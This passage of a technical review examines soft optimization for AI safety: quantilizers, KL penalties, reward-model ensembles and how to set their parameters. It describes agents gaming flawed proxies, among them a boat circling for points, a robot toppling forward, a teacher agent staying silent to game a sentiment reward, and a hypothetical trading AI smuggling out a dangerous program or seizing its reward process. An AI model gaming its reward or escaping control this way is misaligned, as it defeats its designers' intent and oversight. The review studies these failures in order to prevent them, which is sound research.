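Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the worst-case formula. If θ is the adversary's penalty per nat of KL divergence, the formula gives the mean when θ is very large and the lowest score in the ensemble as θ approaches 0. The variance rule, with a coefficient of 1/(2θ), is exact when the rewards are normally distributed.

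Suppose eight of ten models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 0.8, the lowest score is 0 and the variance is 0.16.

| θ | Exact worst-case score | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

At θ = 0.05, the variance rule gives a lower score than any model in the ensemble, so no reweighting of the ten models can produce it.

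Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models and used a much larger model to stand in for human judgement. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 draws, ensembles improved final quality over single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean score led to overoptimization, but using its lowest score or penalising variance among its scores did not.

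In reinforcement learning, these two cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty, and at λ = 0.01 they prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2, which reduced quality considerably. So with information about which responses are doubtful, the general penalty for leaving γ could be 20 times weaker.

### One coefficient or two

The worst-case formula for uncertain rewards sets θ = λ, which gives the variance rule a coefficient of 1/(2λ) and adds no other parameter to tune. Hahami and colleagues say that θ and λ play distinct roles and need not be equal, but that they set them equal for simplicity.

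However, when the coefficients are tied, lowering λ also makes the adversary stronger. This is odd because a designer would normally lower λ when they trust the proxy more, to let the agent pursue it further. If the coefficients are separate, θ determines which response the agent favours and λ determines how strongly. In the example, the worst-case scores of X and Y are equal at θ = 1.75. The agent favours Y below that value and X above it, whatever λ is.

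The experiments do not support tying the variance coefficient to λ. Coste and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.5, which corresponds to θ = 1, worked best for best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, a λ of 0.01 worked best, and the tied rule would then set the coefficient to 50. This comparison is rough because the two methods differ. Hahami and colleagues, who ran no experiments of their own, suggest that a freely chosen coefficient may work because it compensates for poor estimates of the variance.

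Those estimates are a weak point. With five models, the relative error in the variance is about 71%, even if the models are independent draws from the designers' beliefs. Standard reward-model training also discards information about confidence by giving a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. Hahami and colleagues recommend training on graded preferences instead.

Models in an ensemble can also share a mistake. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their models on the same data and varied only the random seed. If every model gave circling in the boat race a score of 2, the variance would be zero, and the mean, the lowest score and the variance rule would all give 2.

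## Choosing the quantile and the penalty strength

Under the worst-case interpretation, the size of the ambiguity set, which represents how wrong the proxy could be, determines both the quantile q and the penalty λ. Designers therefore have to measure or bound the proxy's error before they can justify a value for either.

### Estimating k from samples

The best quantile depends on k, the limit on the average hidden cost under γ. To estimate k, designers can sample actions from γ or use existing records of human behaviour, then have people carefully judge how good each action really was.

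How well this works depends on how concentrated the cost is. Suppose the average hidden cost is 0.005 and people judge 1,000 actions.

- If the cost is 0.05 on a tenth of actions, designers can typically be 95% confident that the average is below about 0.006.
- If it is 0.5 on a hundredth of actions, the limit rises to about 0.008.
- If it is 50 on one action in 10,000, the sample contains no costly action 90% of the time, and the estimate is zero.

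For rare catastrophes, it is better to bound the rate directly. If γ causes a catastrophe with probability r per draw, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − r)^n. This equals 5% when r is about 3/n. Designers who see no catastrophe in n draws can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, and by Taylor's bound a q-quantilizer's risk is below

3/(nq).

With a million samples and q = 0.01, the risk is below 0.0003 per action. Designers could get the same limit by testing 10,000 of the quantilizer's own actions and seeing no catastrophe, but that would require letting the untested agent act. Using records of what people have already done adds no new risk, and the same records can be used to limit the risk for any proxy and any q.

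A sample without catastrophes bounds their probability but not their cost, so designers have to supply the cost themselves. In the running example, where k = 0.005, if a catastrophe costs 100 times the range of U, a million clean samples are still consistent with k being 0.0003 higher, which raises the best quantile only from 0.100 to 0.103. If a catastrophe costs 10,000 times the range, k could be as high as 0.035, which raises the best quantile to 0.26 and lowers the guarantee from 0.90 to 0.74.

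The allowance must also cover actions that the proxy underrates. Carey extends Taylor's bound to proxies that may underrate any action by up to b. The guarantee becomes

E_p[U] − (k + b)/q + b,

so the best quantile is the one for an allowance of k + b. With b = 0.015 in the running example, it rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit but never overrates one by more than C, the best guarantee comes from either copying γ or maximizing U, and no quantile in between is better.

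### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy:

- **Mountain Car.** A car should reach a finish line as quickly as possible. The proxy is how far right it is, and the maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot should stay up and move forward. The proxy is how far it leans forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over.
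- **Video Pinball.** The proxy is the game score, and the true score subtracts a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers. The maximizer trapped the ball there.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked human demonstrations by the proxy, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate them.

| | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 901 | 3,835 | 380 |
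| Demonstrations left at q = 0.01 | 9 | 38 | 4 |
| Quantilizers against the maximizer | Better | Better | Better |
| Quantilizers against imitating everything | Somewhat worse | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q | Somewhat worse |

According to the abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it clearly beat imitation only once. The methods section also gives the range of quantiles tested as 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.

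Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's guarantee applies, because the hidden cost there can't be negative. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey points out that the guarantee covers the exact quantilizer, whereas these agents saw only samples from γ and learned to imitate them imperfectly. Part of the reason may be that a low q leaves few demonstrations to learn from, only four games in the case of pinball.

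The experiments don't test the rule for choosing q, because Carey did not estimate k and compare the recommended quantile with the best one. They suggest that q = 0.01 can work when demonstrations are plentiful and the proxy ranks them well.

### Deriving q from a tested proxy

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen derives the policy, and with it the effective q, from a tested limit on the proxy's error. In his toy example, the effective q falls from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about the proxy improves.

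Designers without held-out data for the test can use theoretical bounds, but these tend to be loose. Gillen cites an upper bound of about 16% on the error of a digit classifier whose estimated error was 1.8%.

If designers overestimated k by a factor of nine in the running example, they would choose q = 0.3 instead of 0.1. With the correct k, that quantilizer guarantees 0.83 instead of 0.90. Underestimating k by a factor of nine gives q = 0.033 and also a guarantee of 0.83. The two mistakes lower the guarantee equally, but overestimating k always reduces the proxy score, while underestimating it does harm only if the errors fall where the agent acts.

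Gillen expects people to be tempted to bypass this kind of caution, because it limits what the agent can do.

### The errors that λ allows for

For the KL penalty, the corresponding quantity is the exponential average E_γ[e^{c/λ}]. In a comment on Gillen's post, the KL game has an adjustable radius ε, which in this notation limits ln E_γ[e^{c/λ}] to ε. Raising the radius from 0 to ε lets the adversary add λε to the cost of every action. This lowers the guarantee by λε but doesn't change which policy is best, so designers only need to choose λ.

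Suppose the hidden cost is normal under γ, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives

E_p[c] ≤ λ·KL(p‖γ) + s²/(2λ).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = s/√(2·KL), where it equals s·√(2·KL). In the running example, s = 0.1 gives a best λ of about 0.05 and a guarantee of 0.75. Halving s to 0.05 lowers the best λ to about 0.021 and raises the guarantee to 0.86.

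Unseen catastrophes are a bigger problem for KL-regularized optimization than for a quantilizer. If n samples contain no catastrophe of cost C, its rate can be as high as 3/n, which can add as much as (3/n)·e^{C/λ} to the exponential average. With a million samples and λ = 0.1, this lowers the guarantee by less than 0.07 as long as C is below λ·ln(n/3) ≈ 1.27. For larger C, the guarantee falls almost one for one with C.

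For a catastrophe with a loss of 100, designers would need λ of about 20 to keep the reduction below 0.01. The agent would then average 0.504, almost the same as copying γ. The same million samples bound a 0.1-quantilizer's loss from the catastrophe at 0.003.

For the chi-squared penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for correlated proxies multiplies √χ² by σ·√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under γ. In the running example, r = 0.9 and this coefficient is 0.126. Designers can estimate r from a modest number of judged actions. With 100 judged actions and roughly normal rewards, the standard error of r is about 0.02, so the coefficient ranges from about 0.11 to 0.14 within one standard error.

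Like an estimate of the hidden cost's standard deviation, an estimate of the correlation from samples misses rare accidents. If the proxy is exact except for a one-in-a-million accident with a cost of 100, the correlation in most samples will be 1, which suggests using no penalty. But the true correlation is 0.945, and the coefficient should be 0.33·σ.

Laidlaw and colleagues say that theory is less clear about the KL coefficient, so they searched a wider range of values for it. For chi-squared, they tried coefficients from σ down to σ/100, or down to σ/10,000 for language models. By their theorem, σ/100 is correct only if r is about 0.99995.

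### Detection-error probabilities

Economists face a similar problem in choosing θ, the penalty per nat for departing from a reference model. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, choose θ by asking how easily data could distinguish the worst-case model from the reference model.

Suppose the two models are equally likely beforehand, and a statistician picks whichever makes the observed data more probable. The *detection-error probability* is the chance of picking the wrong one. It is 50% when the models are identical and falls toward zero as they become easier to tell apart. If θ is so low that the worst-case model is easy to detect, the agent is guarding against a model that its data could already have ruled out. The economist therefore raises θ until the worst-case model is plausibly hard to detect.

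In the simplest case, nature shifts the mean of a standard normal shock by w in every period. After N periods, the detection-error probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −w·√N/2. The table uses 200 periods, or fifty years of quarterly data.

| Shift w | KL divergence over 200 periods (nats) | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 38.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 24.0% |
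| 0.2 | 4 | 7.9% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 0.2% |

Anderson and colleagues judge that shifts somewhat below 0.2 are hard to detect and that a shift of 0.4 is easy to detect. They conclude that fear of hard-to-detect errors could explain a substantial part, but not all, of the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets.

They also find that the right θ depends on the environment. A given θ produces a worst-case model that is easier to detect when consumption growth is persistent than when it is independent from one period to the next. An economist should therefore recalibrate θ for each environment if it represents doubt about the model, but keep it fixed if it represents a taste for avoiding risk.

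Designers could apply the same test to reward errors. Suppose people judge N actions drawn from γ, and each judgement has random noise with standard deviation η. If the hidden cost is spread over many actions, the detection-error probability stays above 10% as long as the root-mean-square cost under γ is below about 2.56·η/√N. With 1,000 judgements and η = 0.5, this limit is about 0.04. Designers can use the limit as the standard deviation in the chi-squared penalty.

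### Why more data may not help

A limit of this kind shrinks as data accumulate. Quadrupling the number of observations halves the error that can go undetected, and with unlimited data the ambiguity set would contain only the reference model. Anderson and colleagues' decision maker still treats doubt about the reference model as permanent, because gathering enough data to remove it would take too long.

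A reward can also stay faulty however much data the designers collect. In the boat race, the game score is known exactly, and it still gives 2 for circling. A reward model learned from people's comparisons has both kinds of error. One comes from having too few comparisons and shrinks as more are collected. The other comes from what the comparisons leave out or get wrong, such as a preference for confident answers, and more comparisons from the same people reproduce it.

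Suppose that in the running example the first part of k is 0.0002 and the second is 0.005. Designers who counted only the first part would choose q = 0.02, which guarantees 0.73. The correct choice is q = 0.10, which guarantees 0.90.

Held-out data from the same source measure only the first part, which limits Gillen's proposal. To measure the second part, designers need a more accurate source than the one that supplied the training labels, such as an expert with more time or a record of the actual outcomes.

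### Overoptimization curves and KL budgets

To measure overoptimization, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained small proxy models on the preferences of a large "gold" reward model, optimized against the proxies and plotted the gold score against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, then levelled off or fell. The divergence at the peak of such a curve is a natural *KL budget*, or target for how far the policy may move. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple rule for its effect.

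Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. After M comparisons, a policy with a KL budget of K can improve on γ by at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The minimum comes from two limits. The first, σ·√(2K), follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, with the true reward in place of the cost. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than the best of those 2pM. The highest of m normal variables is about σ·√(2·ln m) above average, so the second limit is about σ·√(2·ln(2pM)).

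Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow in line with ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If there are 1,000 prompts with separate responses, p is 0.001, and 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats. For roughly normal proxy scores with standard deviation s, the penalty strength λ is s/√(2K), so the tenfold increase in comparisons lowers λ only from 0.28·s to 0.24·s.

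They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score and fitted better than rules in which the improvement grows linearly or with the square root of M. It also held with noisy labels and with best-of-n sampling.

In this design, however, the gold model both supplies the training labels and scores the result, so the labels contain no systematic error. When people supply the labels, the rule probably gives only an upper limit on the budget. The rule also concerns average quality, so it can't be used to judge the risk of rare catastrophes.

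Developers can fix a target K and let training adjust λ to reach it, as Kwa and colleagues did in their experiment with the word "the". Doubling every proxy score doesn't change the policy if K is fixed, but if λ is fixed, it has the same effect as halving λ. Fixing K therefore means assuming that the proxy's errors grow with its scores. A target averaged over prompts can also hide large departures on a few of them, since an average of 2 nats permits 200 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

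### Training without a KL term

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* removes the KL penalty from the objective and changes the reward instead. For each prompt, an adversary may alter the responses' scores by a total of δ. The agent minimizes its worst-case *regret*, the gap between its reward and the reward of the best policy for the altered scores.

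As δ approaches zero, the agent always takes the top-scoring response, and as δ grows, its policy approaches a uniform distribution over all responses, not γ. Most possible responses from a language model are gibberish, so in theory more caution doesn't return the agent to trusted behaviour. The practical algorithm avoids this by using small groups of responses sampled from the model being trained.

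The KL divergence still affects the choice of δ:

δ = δ₀ + α·KL(p‖γ).

The paper models the formula on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, treating the inequality's unknown exponential average as a constant. It sets δ₀ from a pilot run and leaves α for the developer to tune. The developer therefore still chooses how strongly to penalize drift, but drift now strengthens the adversary instead of directly reducing the score.

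The new method's gold score on held-out prompts peaked at 1.43 during training. GRPO, a common method that compares sampled responses with one another, peaked at 1.27 without a KL penalty. PPO peaked at 1.20, and a version of the new method that guarded against the worst-case reward instead of regret peaked at 0.79. A developer with no gold model would have to guess when to stop training, and stopping early limits the distance from γ much as a larger λ does. Successful training without a KL term therefore doesn't show that developers can leave that distance unlimited.

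### Repeated decisions

A limit of 1/q on the density ratio applies to one decision. Taylor illustrates what happens with two. In each of two games, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and γ is uniform. The agent can use q = 0.125 in two ways:

- It can quantilize each game separately, so that both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1.
- It can quantilize the pair, so that it samples uniformly from the top eighth of pairs. These are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5.

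If all the hidden cost lies in pairs where both numbers exceed 0.875, the first agent incurs 64 times the cost of γ and the second incurs 8 times. The first agent earns more on average, 1.875 compared with 1.667. To reduce its cost to 8 times that of γ, it would have to use q = 0.354 in each game, which would lower its average earnings to 1.646.

The gap between the per-decision limit and the overall limit grows quickly with the number of decisions. For 100 such games and an overall multiple of 8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately needs q = 0.98 and earns about 0.51 per game, hardly more than γ. An agent that quantilizes all 100 games together earns about 0.55 per game.

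A KL-regularized agent has the same problem. At λ = 0.1, each game adds 1.30 nats of KL divergence, so 100 games add 130. To keep the total over 100 games at 1.30 nats, designers would have to raise λ to about 1.8.

Designers could avoid such strict limits by assuming that the total hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision. Quantilizing each decision with the same q then multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q, however many decisions there are. Taylor gives an example where this assumption fails. An AI buys or sells one share every minute, and γ chooses each option with probability 1/2. Another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. If the AI chooses its trades so that the record contains the code of a dangerous AI, no single trade is more than twice as likely as under γ. The additive assumption therefore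 implies that the trading AI is at most twice as costly as γ. But the probability of the whole sequence, relative to its probability under γ, doubles with every bit of the code.

Taylor suspects that separate quantilizing is usually safe, but her example shows that the additive assumption alone can't establish this. She leaves open whether some weaker assumption would allow separate quantilizing and still exclude the trading AI.

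Gillen suggests choosing q for the whole plan and then sampling its steps one at a time, each with its probability under the whole-plan distribution given the earlier steps. This keeps the limit on the whole plan, but the agent must estimate at every step how good the rest of the plan could be.

Estimates of k must also match the unit of decision. If harm can build up over a day's work, designers need to count each day as one sample, however many trades it contains.

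### What λ stands for

Each interpretation of the KL penalty gives λ a different meaning, so the same change in circumstances can call for different adjustments.

| | Worst case | Information cost | Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What λ represents | How large a reward error the designers guard against | The price of each nat of deliberation | How weakly a high score counts as evidence of success |
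| What should raise it | Larger errors, or worse catastrophes that the samples can't rule out | Less time, or more expensive computation | Scores that track quality less closely |
| What should lower it | A proxy that passes independent checks on actions from γ | More time, or cheaper computation | Scores that track quality more closely |
| More preference data | Lower it, until only systematic error remains | No change | Lower it if the scores become better evidence |
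| Longer tasks | Raise it if harm can build up across decisions | No change in the price per nat | No change, because the likelihoods of the steps multiply |

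## Whether the base distribution is safe enough

Every guarantee so far is relative to γ, so it is worth little if γ is dangerous or isn't the behaviour its designers intended. *Embedded Agency* compares a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe. But it also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

### Large effects that the proxy leaves out

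Taylor suggests measuring an action's cost by how much worse it leaves the world than doing nothing, with a cost of zero if it leaves the world better. She worries that ordinary actions may do a great deal of both harm and good. A trip to the shops delays other drivers and changes whom they meet, and a long chain of such effects may end very well or very badly. A superintelligent AI might be able to predict which. Under γ, the harm and the good cancel, but a quantilizer may keep most of the harm and lose the good. MIRI lists this among the weaknesses Taylor found in quantilizers.

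Suppose that in the running example every action also changes the distant future by +100 or −100, with equal probability under γ. The average true utility of γ is still 0.5, but its average cost, which counts only the harm, is about 50. With k = 50, Taylor's rule sets q = 1 and the agent copies γ. A 0.1-quantilizer would raise the average score by 0.45. But if 50.5% of its actions harmed the distant future instead of 50%, this would lower average utility by 1, more than twice that gain.

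That imbalance does not arise if the proxy U ranks actions in a way unrelated to their distant effects, because the quantilizer's harm and good then cancel just as γ's do. The ranking must be unrelated to them if nothing anyone could know about an action helps predict its distant effects. The objection therefore has more force when those effects are predictable and the proxy favours actions with bad ones.

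Taylor's own proposal is *targeted-impact* quantilization. As MIRI describes it, the quantilizer must have a low impact only in a restricted domain that designers specify. This lets the agent do more elsewhere, but designers have to know which domain matters.

The hidden cost under γ can also be large because the demonstrators were optimizing for the proxy. Commenters on *When to use quantilization* discuss a school that chooses teachers by their students' test scores. Picking at random from the teachers above some threshold works well if the pool contains a limited amount of inflated performance, but there may be no such limit if every teacher teaches to the test as hard as possible. One commenter suggests that a pass mark would help, because good teachers who care about their students could be confident of passing without teaching to the test, although bad teachers would still do it.

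Designers could instead use test results from before the scores affected anyone's job. But *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure. An estimate of k from the old results may therefore be too low for the teachers who apply now.

### Proxies that underrate some actions

Taylor's bound assumes that the proxy never underrates an action. Carey's *robust reward problem* drops this assumption. It keeps the maxmin game and the limit k on the average cost under γ, but the hidden costs can come from any set instead of having to be non-negative.

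The best policy depends on which costs the set contains.

| Possible hidden costs | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | Quantilizer | Quantilizer's average U − k/q |
| At most C, with no lower limit | Maximizer or copy of γ, whichever does better | The larger of max U − C and E_γ[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Copy of γ | E_γ[U] − k |

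The running example with k = 0.005 and C = 0.3 shows why quantilizing loses its advantage in the middle row. Against the 0.1-quantilizer, the adversary puts a cost of 0.3 on every action in the top tenth. This adds 0.03 to the average cost under γ, which is above the limit k, but the adversary can bring the average back to 0.005 by making the other 90% of actions better than they look by 0.028. The quantilizer never takes those actions, so it gets only 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. Maximizing guarantees more, at 0.7, and copying γ guarantees less, at 0.495.

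Carey proves that no other policy can do better than both. Any policy is a mixture of γ and a remainder that never takes the actions whose probability under the policy is lowest relative to their probability under γ. The adversary puts a cost of C on every action in the remainder and puts the compensating benefits on the actions the remainder never takes. The policy's true utility is then a weighted average of E_γ[U] − k and a number no higher than max U − C, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

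Suppose the errors in the boat race have no limit in either direction, and the adversary puts a cost of 10 on circling and −2 on running aground. The novice circles a tenth of the time and runs aground half the time, so the average cost under γ is zero. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 circles half the time and never runs aground, so its average cost is 5. Multiplying both costs by 1,000 raises the quantilizer's average to 5,000 and leaves γ's at zero. The adversary can do this to any policy other than γ, because any such policy takes some action more often than γ does and another less often.

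A defender of soft optimization can reply that nobody needs to allow for errors of unlimited size. If the hidden cost has a limited standard deviation under γ, the chi-squared bound covers errors of either sign. This reply is weaker when ordinary actions have large distant effects. In the example with effects of ±100, the standard deviation is about 100, so the bound still allows the 0.1-quantilizer's cost to rise by about 300.

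Carey's own view, in *When to use quantilization*, is that errors without limit in either direction are the right model for an AI with a fully general, autonomous task, because of the downstream effects of what the demonstrators did. Imitation would then be the safe choice. Carey mentions brain emulation and factored cognition, which divides a problem into small pieces for human-like reasoning, but expects such projects to produce an AI that thinks faster than people, not better. For some narrower tasks, the losses-only assumption may be reasonable if:

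- the task needs an agent only slightly better than a human demonstrator, by a factor of 1/q;
- people have put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations;
- the AI doesn't make large, unseen benefits rarer;
- scores differ enough between actions to make departing from γ worthwhile.

Carey leaves open whether any important task meets all four conditions.

### When γ is a learned imitation

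Designers usually can't write down the distribution of human behaviour, so they train a model to predict it and use the model as γ. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an agent can stay close to such a model and still act in ways no demonstrator would.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence depends on direction. Training makes KL(human‖model) small, which ensures that the model gives reasonable probability to the things people do, but the model can still give some probability to things they never do. If it gives 1% to such an action and otherwise matches the human distribution, KL(human‖model) is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies this model exactly has KL(agent‖model) = 0, but KL(agent‖human) is infinite.

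Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. This imitator considers every computer program that might describe the human's behaviour, and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that has predicted the human well. Modify it so that it behaves identically until some event E that has never happened before, and from then on pursues a near-maximal U.
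2. The demonstrations contain no instance of E, so they can't distinguish the two programs.
3. If the modification adds Δ bits, the modified programs keep a share of at least 2^{−Δ} of the total weight.
4. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least that much probability to near-maximal pursuit of U. An agent can adopt this behaviour for the rest of its life with a KL divergence of at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

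With Δ = 20, that is about 14 nats in total, however long the agent acts. Δ has to cover descriptions of U and E, a number related to the target value, and a small constant. None of these depends on how careful the human demonstrators were.

More demonstrations help only because more of the simple events have then already occurred, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

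The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal scores are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can secure the highest reward permanently only by taking control of the process that rewards it.

A quantilizer is less exposed to this problem. At Δ = 20, the imitator may give the dangerous behaviour a probability as low as one in a million. As with the one-in-a-million accident, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among whole plans would almost never adopt it, while an agent with the same KL divergence could do so often. But some limits are worse than a KL limit. If designers cap the *total variation distance*, the amount of probability the agent moves between actions, only actions that are optimal under the proxy gain probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens even when γ is a perfect copy of the human.

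#### The silent teacher

To test the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on a separate sentiment model's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

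The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many replies fit into 256 tokens when both speakers are silent. Starting the silence used most of the KL budget, but continuing it used very little because the base model predicts that a pattern will continue. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also changed from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't reliably stay silent.

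Cohen and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with the smaller KL budget, where the base model's budget counts as zero.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

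A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in e^{10} ≈ 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They conclude that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated the training data, although it was within 10 nats of the base model.

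They also gave the agents longer conversations with the same total budget. Silence was about as frequent as in the shorter conversations at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence of an episode instead of the average per token.

The experiment shows an agent using a small KL budget to move a predictive model into a repetitive pattern that a person would find rude, but it supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues say that it doesn't confirm the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour tends to be simple, because silence was simple for other reasons. The 22,000 figure rests on a guess about the training data, and nobody measured how often such exchanges occur in it. Cohen and colleagues also left out one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent got much less reward than the others.

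#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still probable enough, and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them.

| | Run aground | Finish | Circle | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | – |
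| Bayesian imitator, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.05 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

The pessimistic probabilities add up to 0.8, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. An agent can circle while keeping a finite KL divergence from the Bayesian imitator, but not from the pessimistic one.

If the true description of the demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL budget relative to the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget relative to the demonstrator. Likewise, if a quantilizer's density ratio relative to the imitator is at most 1/q, its ratio relative to the demonstrator is also at most 1/q. By keeping more hypotheses, designers can make it as likely as they want that the true description stays in the set.

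However, a larger set leads to more disagreement, so the agent asks for help more often. In an extreme case, it could give every action a probability of zero. An earlier result by Cohen and others is somewhat reassuring. It shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so those probabilities shrink towards zero. But nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They think an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

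#### When the agent can influence γ

A reader of *Explained simply quantilizers* raises another way γ could fail. The reader's children earn points for trying new foods, and they argue about which trivial changes make an old food new. The reader asks whether a superintelligence could likewise produce thousands of trivial variations of an effective, dangerous action.

If γ gives equal probability to every plan on a list that the agent helped to write, the agent could make a dangerous plan more likely by adding variations of it. One dangerous plan among 9,000 ordinary ones has a probability of about 0.01%. With 1,000 variations of it, their combined probability is 10%, and a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked them highest would choose one every time. If γ instead measures how likely a person is to act in a certain way, the variations only share the original plan's probability. Designers therefore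 need to fix γ before the agent starts to search.

### Tasks that γ almost never solves

Even when γ is safe and accurate, a quantilizer can fail because the cut-off is in the wrong place. Suppose γ contains three kinds of action:

- 99% are ordinary, with a proxy score and a true utility of 0.2.
- 0.999% are skilled, with a proxy score and a true utility of 0.8.
- 0.001% are exploits, with a proxy score of 1 and a true utility of −9.

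| q | Chance of an exploit | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.70 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | −0.18 |

At q = 0.1 the agent takes too many mediocre actions, and at q = 0.0001 it takes too many exploits. If γ contained no skilled actions, every high score would come from an exploit, so no quantile would help much and the problem would be the proxy.

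One alternative is to sample from the actions whose scores are within some percentage of the top score. This avoids mediocre actions but makes it easier to select only exploits. In the example, a margin of 25% includes the skilled actions and yields 0.79, while a margin of 10% includes only exploits and yields −9.

A better remedy is to design the task so that safe, high-scoring actions are common. For example, designers could reward an agent for making one paperclip, cap the reward at one, and leave suitable tools nearby. If people can see how to make a paperclip with those tools, at least one safe plan reaches the cap, and there are probably many similar ones. In the numerical example, a cap of 0.8 makes the exploits tie with the skilled actions. If the agent breaks ties in proportion to γ, it takes an exploit only 0.1% of the time at any q up to 0.01, so making q too small does no harm.

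This remedy depends on people knowing that a safe plan exists, which they often don't for the tasks where they most want help. MIRI gives the example of an AI meant to cure cancer. If γ assigns very little probability to reducing cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal illness, a quantilizer is unlikely to do that. But nobody has found a general cure for cancer, so a distribution of human-like actions also assigns very little probability to finding one.

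The table shows what a quantilizer needs to succeed half the time, assuming the proxy ranks the successful actions highest. The last column applies the rule for catastrophe-free samples to give the number designers would need to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per action.

| Chance of success under γ | q needed | Limit on cost, as a multiple of γ's | Catastrophe-free samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
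| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 50 | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000002 | 500,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000002 | 500 million | 150 billion |

A 0.1-quantilizer would succeed at the one-in-a-billion task at most once in 100 million attempts. If q is small enough for the agent to succeed half the time, the bound also allows it to take any equally rare harmful action half the time. With a KL budget, succeeding half the time takes 9.7 nats, which is also enough to cause a one-in-a-billion accident half the time.

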